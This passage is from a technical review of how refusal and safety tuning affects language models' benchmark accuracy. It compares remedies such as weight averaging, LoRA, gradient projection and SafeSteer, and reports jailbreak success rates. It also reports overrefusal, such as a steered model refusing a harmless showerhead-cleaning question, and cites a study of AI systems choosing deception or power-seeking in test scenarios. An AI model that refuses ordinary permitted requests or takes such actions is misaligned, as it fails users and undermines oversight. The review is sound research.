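The training also lowered MMLU scores by 5.5 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 14.5 for Gemma. Gemma's loss is far larger than the zero to three points typical of other experiments. Yet its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose by 3.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of capability. If Gemma wrote out its MMLU answers, refusing one question in five at random would account for the whole loss.

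Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, examined what models would have answered if they had not refused. They gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they used the probabilities it had assigned to the valid options as its first token to calculate an average answer. The score was 1 minus the distance between this average and the average human answer, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model average of 2.8 against a human average of 3.4 would score $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.8$.

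On 29 sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. This suggests that the models could predict public opinion at least as well when they refused as when they answered. However, the two averages cover different questions, and models may have refused the ones whose answers were easier to predict. The gap is also small, and it did not persist on average across a wider set of 222 sensitive questions.

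Zahraei and colleagues also followed one open-weight model, OLMo-32B, through its training. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. Refusals nearly quadrupled, but the remaining answers were no less accurate than after SFT. This fits suppression, although the model may have kept answering only the easier questions. Training may also affect a model's picture of public opinion differently from its knowledge of chemistry or law.

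In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that simple linear models trained on a base model's internal states could sometimes still decode refused information from its instruction-tuned version.

The evidence so far favors suppression for questions that a model answers in writing. There is much less evidence for it on MMLU scored by letter probabilities, where a refusal cannot lower the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations as a hypothesis, which may hold for some models and methods but not others. Treating it as a hypothesis seems right for MMLU, at least until someone runs the retraining test.

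### Side effects of DPO

The DPO loss can decrease even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. This can happen because, when training lowers one token's probability, the other tokens don't gain equally.

Suppose that, partway through a rejected answer, the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens. The rejected answer continues with the least likely token, so training lowers that token's probability. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. If training could change the logits directly, a gradient step of size $\eta$ would lower the rejected token's logit by $\eta(1 - p)$ and raise every other logit by $\eta p$, where $p$ is each token's own probability. With $\eta = 1$, the three logits change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26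 and 0.03.

The middle token has become less likely, although nothing pushed it down directly. If that token was the natural way to start a refusal at that point, training has made the refusal less likely. DPO also pushes up the preferred answer, but only on the tokens in that answer. After the two answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens receive only the downward push.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes earlier work on the squeezing effect, in which training favors the token that was already most likely. It also discusses findings that the preferred answer can lose probability under DPO, and that this does serious harm mainly when the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning. Neither effect has to lower MMLU scores. On an exam question, squeezing would tend to make the model more confident in the letter it was already going to choose. To lower the score,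 training has to change how the model ranks the letters or how it writes its answer.

Yuan's own experiment shows how uneven such side effects can be. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs of answers about companies' financial filings. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers and dates. In the other 171, the model had to call the right software tool instead of a wrong one. None of the pairs involved refusal or harmful requests.

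The training used length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens so that the model can't separate the pairs by length alone. An extra SFT term kept the preferred answers likely. Yuan repeated the training with eight seeds and tested the models on three tasks with 160 questions each. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the change in points, with a 90% interval across seeds.

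| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 (−2.1 to +1.0) |
| Write a structured call to a software tool | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 (−4.6 to −2.5) |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 (−35.7 to −24.7) |

An average over the three tasks would have shown a loss of about 11 points, which describes none of them well.

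At least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely as before. Protecting the likelihood of the preferred answers therefore did not preserve accuracy on the sorting task.

Yuan suggests that the style of the preferred answers may explain the pattern, since a one-label reply is very different from a 200-word analysis. The errors support this only in part. By the end of training, 10.6% of the replies in the sorting task were not valid categories, but another 25.8% were valid categories that were wrong. The invalid replies were invented labels in the right format, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", rather than long analyses. The extraction task's format was also absent from the training pairs, but performance on it hardly fell, perhaps because many of its questions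 concerned the same companies and sections as the training data. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A change in style can also look like a loss of accuracy. Midway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to fall to 61.6% because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the scoring treated these as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%.

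Refusal pairs have a strong style, since every preferred answer declines and many begin with the same few words. MMLU answers are about as short as Yuan's category labels, so training on refusal pairs could plausibly disturb them. DPO can also lower MMLU scores without teaching refusal, as it did when Llama was trained for helpfulness.

### The order of training

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* also trained the three models to refuse questions they could not answer reliably, such as questions about people who don't exist. MMLU scores differed greatly depending on whether this knowledge-refusal tuning came before or after safety tuning. Scores in the table are percentages.

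| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 67.5 | 56.7 |
| Knowledge refusal only | 65.5 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge refusal | 46.6 | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Knowledge refusal, then safety | 61.8 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| Both, shuffled together | 55.4 | 64.3 | 62.5 |

Llama lost 16.3 points when safety training came first and 1.1 in the reverse order. Qwen lost 7.5 points in the first case and gained 1.5 in the second. Both orders used the same kinds of data and the same settings, so the amount of training can't explain a difference this large.

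The researchers suggest that safety tuning made the models less willing to answer in general, before they could learn to refuse more selectively. Llama's refusal rates are consistent with this. It refused 74.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and 49.5% of the trivia questions when safety tuning came before knowledge-refusal tuning, but 15.2% and 30.5% when the order was reversed.

The last stage may also have the most influence. Knowledge-refusal tuning on its own left Llama refusing 59.6% of the safe prompts. The safety data were designed to discourage unnecessary refusals, so using them last could prevent some of these. For Gemma, the effect of safety tuning depended heavily on the starting model. It lowered the original model's MMLU score by 14.5 points but raised the knowledge-tuned model's score by 4.4 points.

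These differences are large, but each seems to rest on a single training run. They also concern two kinds of refusal tuning, so a developer can't use them to decide whether SFT should come before DPO. They do show that the next stage of training can increase or reduce a loss from the previous one, so it is risky to judge a stage by its own before-and-after scores.

### Mislabeled pairs

If a dataset marks the wrong answer as preferred, DPO will change the model without making it safer. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to clean PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, keeping a pair only if the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

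| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer unsafe | Rejected answer safe | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 6,962 (16.0%) |
| HH-RLHF | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 3,969 (8.0%) |

PKU-SafeRLHF has about 35,700 unsafe preferred answers, and HH-RLHF has about 43,100 safe rejected answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, at least 80% of the pairs must contain two unsafe answers, because so few of the rejected answers are safe. In HH-RLHF, at least 80% must contain two safe answers. Many of the pairs counted above therefore don't have reversed labels. Most raw pairs teach the model to prefer one harmful answer over another, or one harmless answer over another, and teach it little about when to refuse.

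Some labels mark the less safe answer as preferred. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas. The preferred answer discusses where to hide the plate, while the rejected one is only a question about whether anything would help.

GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, but probably too few to change the overall results. It agreed with human raters on 93% of 200 model answers to harmful prompts, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it missed a harmful answer.

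Kumar and colleagues trained only on cleaned pairs, so their results don't show how label errors affect MMLU scores. Two other experiments suggest that these errors are not the main cause of Llama's losses. Niu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF's own safety labels, and Llama lost 6.0 points from DPO. Sun and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with written refusals, and Llama still lost 4.9. These two experiments also differed in other ways, so label errors could explain some of the gap. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the 6,962 cleaned pairs and another on 6,962 random pairs from the raw dataset.

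Label errors can increase the capability lost in reaching a given refusal rate, though. If four out of five pairs do nothing for safety, a developer needs far more training to reach that rate, and each extra step could impair the model's other abilities.

### Do small models lose more?

The idea that small models lose more capability from alignment training, known as a higher alignment tax, predates most open-weight chat models. In the 2022 paper that introduced HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues trained models of many sizes with reinforcement learning on human preferences. The small models got worse on a range of general tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. The training taught helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the results do not isolate the effect of refusals.

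Sun and colleagues ran a closer test, tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same refusal data. The last two columns of the table give each loss as a share of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Parameters | MMLU before (%) | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Share lost after SFT | Share lost after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 37.14 | 36.57 | 36.78 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
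| 3 billion | 65.36 | 63.14 | 64.64 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 7 billion | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.43 | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In percentage points, the middle model lost the most from both methods. As a share of the score above guessing, the losses from DPO shrink as the models grow, which looks like the pattern from 2022. But these shares are based on very few questions. If the test had 1,400 questions, as the scores suggest, the smallest model lost five correct answers after DPO, the middle model lost ten, and the largest model lost one. The standard error of each difference is about 14 questions, so only the 3-billion-parameter model's loss of 31 correct answers after SFT is distinguishable from noise.

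A larger gain in safety doesn't explain that loss either. On the jailbreak test StrongReject, SFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 26 points, compared with 48 for the smallest model and 46 for the largest.

Other results also give little reason to think size is decisive. Gemma-2-9B was the largest of the three models in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* and lost the most from safety tuning. Barmina and colleagues measured a loss of 4.2 points in a 27-billion-parameter model. Across 17 models, Zahraei and colleagues found almost no relation between size and how much more often a model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones (rank correlation 0.17, which could easily be chance).

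Small models may still lose more accuracy than large ones under some kinds of training, but the evidence doesn't show this for refusal tuning. Between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, any effect of size is too small for these tests to detect.

### Why Llama loses more than Qwen

Accuracy loss differs much more clearly between model families than between model sizes. Llama lost far more accuracy than Qwen in both DPO experiments and after SFT in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*. In each experiment, both models trained on the same safety data, so label errors alone can't explain the gap.

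DPO may have changed Llama more than it changed Qwen. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, it raised Llama's StrongReject score by 41 points and Qwen's by only 19. But SFT raised Qwen's score by 46 points while lowering its MMLU accuracy by just 1.5 points, and it made Llama almost as safe as DPO did while lowering its MMLU accuracy by 1.1. Both families can therefore change a lot in how they handle harmful requests without losing much accuracy.

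Llama may also have become worse at giving answers in the required form. DPO lowered its score by 26 points on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, and lowered Qwen's by 1 point. The models wrote out their MMLU answers, so Llama may have lost marks for answers in the wrong form. This can't be the full explanation, because SFT followed by DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by nearly as much (24 points) but its MMLU score by only 2.1 points.

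The number of updates probably affects how much accuracy a model loses in SFT. Llama lost 1.1 points in the experiment by Sun and colleagues and 5.5 in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* used twice the learning rate and batches of 8 examples instead of 128, so it made 16 times as many updates per pass through the same amount of data. Qwen lost about 1.5 points in both, so the stronger training seems to have lowered accuracy further only in Llama.

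Qwen's answers may be harder to disturb than Llama's. Although the two models score about the same, Llama may have more near-ties between its top two answer letters, which a small change can flip. Before any safety training, Qwen scored 78% and Llama 46% on AdvGLUE, which uses deliberately confusing wording. This is only a hint, because confusing wording and changed parameters are different disturbances, and nobody seems to have compared the gap between the top two answer letters in the two models.

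Qwen may be the exception, rather than Llama. Gemma lost more than Llama from the same safety tuning, and Yi-1.5-9B lost more than Llama when Kumar and colleagues replaced ordinary DPO with their stronger curriculum version. Qwen lost the least in both cases. Its developers may have trained it on more exam-style questions, which would give it practice at the kind of answer MMLU requires, but none of these experiments tested that. Qwen models can still lose accuracy, as one did when it fell 4.2 points after Barmina and colleagues tuned it on 14 repeated refusals.

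## What reduces the loss?

Most remedies limit how far, or in which directions, refusal tuning can move a model's parameters. Weaker safety training also preserves MMLU scores, so a remedy succeeds only if the model keeps both its MMLU score and its resistance to harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on the same two models and refusal data they had used to compare SFT with DPO. Each table cell gives the MMLU score, then the score on the jailbreak test StrongReject, where higher is safer. Before training, Llama scored 71.1 on MMLU and 56.6 on StrongReject, and Qwen scored 73.5 and 44.8.

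| Protection | Llama: SFT | Llama: DPO | Llama: SFT, then DPO | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: DPO | Qwen: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 / 97.3 | 66.2 / 97.7 | 69.0 / 99.9 | 72.0 / 90.5 | 73.4 / 63.6 | 72.1 / 95.5 |
| General data | 67.4 / 71.4 | 71.4 / 57.3 | 66.7 / 75.7 | 69.9 / 70.4 | 73.2 / 46.9 | 70.9 / 73.2 |
| Weight averaging | 70.6 / 77.3 | 70.4 / 73.2 | 70.2 / 83.3 | 72.6 / 66.7 | 74.0 / 50.1 | 72.9 / 73.4 |
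| LoRA | 69.1 / 96.6 | 69.6 / 87.4 | 61.2 / 99.9 | 71.5 / 95.5 | 73.4 / 69.0 | 64.8 / 100.0 |
| Gradient projection | 70.9 / 94.8 | 71.6 / 85.9 | 70.0 / 94.5 | 73.2 / 87.4 | 72.8 / 72.6 | 70.6 / 97.1 |

With about 1,400 MMLU questions, a gap of less than two points between two runs could be chance, so most of the remedies had little measurable loss to reduce. The clear exception is Llama, which lost 4.9 points after DPO without protection.

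### Mixing in general data

The oldest remedy is to add ordinary examples to the safety data, so that each update also improves the model's ordinary answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the general gradient is $(1, 0)$, the safety gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the step size is 0.1. A pure safety step lowers the safety loss by 0.10 and raises the general loss by 0.06. If training instead follows the sum of the two gradients, $(0.4, 0.8)$, both losses fall by 0.04, so the safety loss falls less than half as much as it does with the pure safety step.

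Sun and colleagues added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions with rated answers, to their 10,000 refusals. DPO on the combined data returned Llama's MMLU score to its starting level but erased almost all of the safety gain on StrongReject, leaving the model only 0.7 points above its original score. Its average over the four safety tests fell to 56.5, below the original 62.7. The model still trained on all 10,000 refusals, so the general data must have weakened their effect.

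After SFT, MMLU scores were lower with general data than without it, by 2.6 points for Llama and 2.1 points for Qwen. These differences are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The general data came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from other language models, and learning to imitate those answers also changes a model.

The answers in the general data are also long, and that data made up about 84% of the tokens in the SFT mixture. If the training loss gave every token equal weight, the ordinary answers would have far outweighed the refusals. Including them increased training time from 1 hour and 49 minutes for the refusals alone to 4 hours and 5 minutes.

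Mixing in general data can work better than this. BFPO, which sets a target for how far apart two answers should move, also trains on general data. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained four models with BFPO. None changed by more than 0.2 points on MMLU, and harmful answers became less common in three of the four. BFPO's safety labels, which plain DPO on general pairs lacks, may be one reason for the better results.

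### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no extra training. The developer keeps the model from before refusal tuning and combines its parameters with those of the tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned one. A developer can test several values in between.

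In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared many remedies, including averaging the model's weights from before and after training. Simple averaging gave the best trade-off between what the model gained from the training and what it forgot. They studied reinforcement learning from human preferences in general, not refusal tuning specifically.

Averaging can beat weaker training only if the safety gain and the loss in general ability grow at different rates as the parameters move. Suppose the gain is proportional to the distance moved and the loss is proportional to the square of that distance. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the averaged model would keep 40% of the safety gain and suffer only 16% of the loss.

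Llama's results after DPO happen to be close to this. The averaged model kept 40% of the gain on StrongReject and about 15% of the loss on MMLU, although the MMLU figure depends on only ten questions. It scored 70.4 on MMLU, compared with 66.2 for the tuned model.

In all six comparisons, averaging kept MMLU within about a point of the original score, but it preserved only 28% to 62% of the safety gain on StrongReject. This is a poor tradeoff for Qwen after DPO, which had lost almost nothing on MMLU before averaging.

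### Training fewer parameters

LoRA trains only small matrices added to the model. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, it reduced Llama's MMLU loss after DPO from 4.9 to 1.4 points and kept three quarters of the gain on StrongReject. After SFT, it made no clear difference to either model's MMLU score.

It made the loss larger than training all the parameters did when DPO followed SFT. Llama fell to 61.2% instead of 69.0%, and Qwen fell to 64.8% instead of 72.1%. Both models resisted nearly every jailbreak.

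Much of this drop probably came from withheld or badly formed answers. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama's score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. A model that knew no science but always picked an option would score about 25%. Llama also followed explicit instructions only 17% of the time on IFEval, down from 67%.

The learning rate may explain why LoRA did so much damage. Sun and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $10^{-6}$ for training all the parameters. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but a rate that is safe for one stage of training may be too high for two. Barmina and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 1, and their model still lost 4.2 points.

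*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reaches a much more favorable conclusion. In its experiments, SFT on refusals with LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full training did, with little harm to their reasoning. Those models had only one stage of training, SFT, so the result doesn't conflict with the collapse after two stages. But the title is too broad for a developer who plans to add DPO.

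### Penalizing distance from the original model

Many developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the tuned and original models assign to each answer $y$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training then maximizes the reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$. If the two models behave identically on a prompt, the penalty is zero.

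Suppose that, on a harmful prompt, the original model complies with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and that training reverses these numbers. If we treat each kind of response as a single answer, the divergence is $0.1\log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.76$. This penalty comes entirely from the change the developer wanted. Like DPO's frozen copy, the penalty does not directly protect answers to exam questions.

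Niu and colleagues tested the penalty with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a separate safety model scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. If three answers score 1 (safe) and one scores 0 (unsafe), each safe answer gets a small push up and the unsafe one gets a larger push down.

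Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models much safer but substantially reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty prevented most of that reduction but also removed much of the safety gain. Niu and colleagues show this in a chart without exact scores, so readers can't calculate the trade-off for MMLU. They also give two values for the penalty's strength, $\beta$, 0.1 in the text and 0.001 in a table of settings. It is unclear which value produced this result, and a result at one strength is little evidence of what would happen at others.

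Penalizing drift from the original model more strongly may not be enough either. DPO's $\beta$ controls a similar penalty, and Llama lost 5 to 6 points in both DPO experiments even though they used very different $\beta$ values.

The penalty also made each GRPO step 34% slower for Llama and 37% slower for Qwen, because the frozen copy has to process every answer.

### Removing the conflicting part of each update

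Gradient projection removes the part of the safety update that would affect general ability and keeps the rest. The version by Sun and colleagues works as follows:

1. Every 30 updates in SFT, or every 5 in DPO, the program takes a small batch from each of two reference sets. One has 200 examples of helpful answers, and the other has 200 examples of truthful ones. It computes the gradient of the loss on each batch.
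2. It turns the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, $u_1$ and $u_2$. To do this, it subtracts from the second gradient whatever overlaps with the first. If almost nothing remains, it drops the second vector.
3. At every update, it subtracts from the safety gradient the parts that lie along these vectors, and then takes an ordinary step with what is left.

The formula for the remaining gradient is

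$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_1\rangle u_1 - \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_2\rangle u_2$$

The two-parameter example has only one general gradient, $(1, 0)$. Projection turns the safety gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0, 0.8)$. The update is now perpendicular to the general gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, the general loss no longer rises by 0.06. The safety loss falls by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$ instead of 0.10, which keeps nearly two thirds of the safety improvement from that step.

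Projection also prevents safety training from lowering the general loss by accident. If the safety gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$, an ordinary step would lower the general loss by 0.06. The projected gradient would again be $(0, 0.8)$, which would leave the general loss unchanged.

Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient gives the fastest local improvement in safety among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged. Any such direction is perpendicular to the general gradients, so only the part of the safety gradient that is also perpendicular to them can contribute. The projected gradient is that part, so moving along it improves safety fastest.

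This guarantee holds for very small steps and for the losses on the reference examples. MMLU accuracy can still fall if those examples don't represent the knowledge it tests, or if the vectors become outdated between refreshes. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the update separately for each parameter, so the actual step may no longer be perpendicular to the general gradients.

Projection helped most clearly with Llama after DPO, where it raised the MMLU score from 66.2% to 71.6%. The model's StrongReject score fell from 97.7 to 85.9, but it refused 95% of XSTest's harmful prompts, up from 81%. Its average over the four safety tests was about the same as without projection.

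In the other five comparisons, the difference on MMLU was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen scored lower with projection than without it in two of its three comparisons, and after SFT followed by DPO it scored 2.9 points below the original model. The evidence that the method helps on MMLU therefore comes mainly from one result for one model.

Refreshing the vectors more often lowered Qwen's MMLU score, although in theory it should give better protection. After SFT, the score was 73.3% with no refreshes, 73.2% with a refresh every 30 updates, 72.3% with one every 15 and 71.4% with one every 5. Scores followed the same downward trend after DPO, but there frequent refreshes also made the model safer, so stronger safety training may account for the lower scores. In SFT, safety hardly changed.

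Frequently refreshing the vectors protected Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that a model answers in its own words. SFT cut the score from 3.3% to 0.8%. Projection brought it back to 3.6% with frequent refreshes, but to 1.0% with vectors that were never refreshed. The protection also seems fairly broad, since reference examples from school mathematics alone brought the score back to 3.4%.

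Projection adds less overhead than general data does, but SFT with projection still took 2 hours and 56 minutes, 61% longer than without it, and processed about 11% more tokens.

### Keeping each layer's output unchanged

Niu and colleagues apply projection to the layers of the network. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. They run 1,000 general examples from common sense, mathematics and programming through the original model, and collect the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If the training changes the weights by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K = 0$, then

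$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer's output on all those examples stays the same. The changes that satisfy this condition form what Niu and colleagues call the null space of $K$.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and general text always produces the input $(1, 0)$. The safety gradient for the layer's two weights is again $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Projection sets the first number to zero, so a step of 0.1 changes the weights by $(0, -0.08)$ and doesn't change the output on general text. If a harmful prompt produces the input $(0.5, 1)$, the output changes by −0.08, so the model can learn to respond differently.

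The protection in this example holds even when the step is large. In real layers, general text produces inputs in so many directions that hardly any direction is completely unused. Niu and colleagues therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue of $KK^T$ below 0.0005 as free. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the inputs point in that direction. Because general text may use these directions a little, each update can still slightly change the layer's output on it, and the method guarantees nothing for text unlike the 1,000 examples.

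They also prove that a small enough projected step doesn't make the safety objective worse. The step might not improve it either. If the entire safety gradient lies in protected directions, projection reduces it to zero, and there is no update.

Niu and colleagues combined the projection with GRPO and removed the KL penalty. They trained on 11,000 safety examples and no general data.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
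|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.8 | 63.6 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.7 | 71.7 | 10.7 | 3.2 |

The last two columns show averages over the same seven sets of harmful requests used in the comparison of eight training methods. No other method in that comparison made both models this safe, and the MMLU scores barely changed. Each training step took only 5% longer for Llama and 8% longer for Qwen than with GRPO without a KL penalty.

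Li and colleagues got a much weaker result when they trained four models with the same method. MMLU scores again held steady, changing by at most 0.14 points. But the average rate of harmful answers fell only for Qwen3-4B, from 2.9% to 1.2%. It stayed at 3.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rose by about 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Part of the discrepancy may come from a different safety judge, lower starting rates and less careful tuning of another team's method. The method's success on Llama and Qwen is promising but unsettled until a third team reproduces the large safety gain.

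### Training only the words of refusal

Li and colleagues propose SafeSteer, a method based on the idea that refusing requires changing only a few words. It uses the model as its own teacher.

The researchers build the teacher by comparing the model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal. They add this direction inside the network at every token, which makes the model refuse nearly everything. For example, when a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead, the Qwen2.5 teacher warns that doing so can harm health and the environment.

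The teacher would be useless as an assistant, but its refusals show which words matter for refusal. The researchers have it answer the 160 harmless instructions and compare its probability for each token with the original model's. At every position, the 200 tokens with the largest relative increase get one vote each. The 50 tokens with the most votes, including "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", become the safety tokens.

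The original model then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position in an answer, training minimizes

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 safety tokens, $p_s(v)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $v$, and $p_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability. An ordinary KL divergence would include the whole vocabulary and would push the model toward the teacher on every word.

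Suppose the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 at some position and the model gives it 0.05. The slope of that token's term is $\log(0.05/0.6) + 1 \approx -1.5$, so training raises the model's probability. The slope reaches zero at $0.6/e \approx 0.22$. Each term therefore stops raising the model's probability well below the teacher's, which limits how much of the teacher's tendency to refuse everything the model can learn.

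Li and colleagues removed this limit by rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1. Harmful answers became rarer in three of the four models, but average general ability fell by 4.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B compared with the normal version.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.61 | 70.67 | 2.87 | 0.91 |
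| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.70 | 71.63 | 4.59 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.19 | 61.64 | 5.26 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.72 | 64.63 | 3.75 | 3.54 |

For Qwen2.5, the paper reports an average of 1.48% after training, but the seven scores it lists average 1.60%. The method clearly made the two Qwen models safer and barely lowered their MMLU scores. Llama-3-8B also kept its MMLU score, but its safety improved so little that this is little evidence that the method can make a model safer without reducing its capability.

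These scores come from answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, where answers are more random, Llama-3.2-3B's average over five general tests fell from 60.1% to 55.6%, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming.

SafeSteer also depends on choosing the right tokens. When Li and colleagues used the original Llama-3-8B instead of the teacher to write the answers for the vote, the vote selected mostly line breaks. Training on those raised the success rate of attacks in one test from 1% to 75%. Because the teacher is built from the model's own tendency to refuse, the method doesn't suit a purely pretrained model and would probably work poorly on an abliterated one.

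The computing cost is small. Training makes one pass through the 100 prompts in batches of four, or 25 steps, on two GPUs.

### Adding safety data during pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can teach it about safety before it becomes an assistant. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite harmful passages with context and warnings. They turned the worst material into conversations that end in a refusal and into lessons about why the request is wrong.

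Every version later received the same kind of instruction tuning, including refusals, and almost never complied with harmful requests afterwards. The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary school mathematics. The attack success rate of the standard model rose to 38.8%. Other versions did as follows:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training (%) |
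|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the model less robust. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because the model never learns how to respond to harmful material. Adding special tokens that mark unsafe passages further reduced the attack success rate, to 8.4%.

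The model with refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9% over nine tests, almost the same as the standard model's 42.8%. Its MMLU score was higher, at 28.8% compared with 27.4%, but both scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that MMLU could hardly show a loss. TriviaQA is more informative for such small models, and the score on it fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. The benchmark table leaves out the safest version, which used special tokens.

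*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports some loss of capability in larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of the pretraining data consisted of artificial documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. Each model then chose between two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Before instruction tuning, the documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. This test measures which action a model predicts an AI assistant would take, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

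All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, and the researchers compared their general ability.

| Artificial documents added | MMLU | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| In the last tenth of training | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

In Tice and colleagues' study, MMLU scores fell from 0.53 to 0.47, which is a larger drop than most losses from refusal tuning and far more than the choice of questions could explain. Scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell by up to 11 points. Tice and colleagues describe the overall loss as minimal and MMLU as largely consistent.

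The documents may not have caused all of this, because each version comes from a single training run and the data order also differed for some. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Adding the documents late costs much less because the developer can start from an existing model, but MMLU scores also fell the most when the documents were added late.

### Comparing the remedies

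In the table, "safety gain" means the improvement over the model before safety training, except in the two pretraining rows, which compare separately trained models.

| Remedy | MMLU | Safety | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
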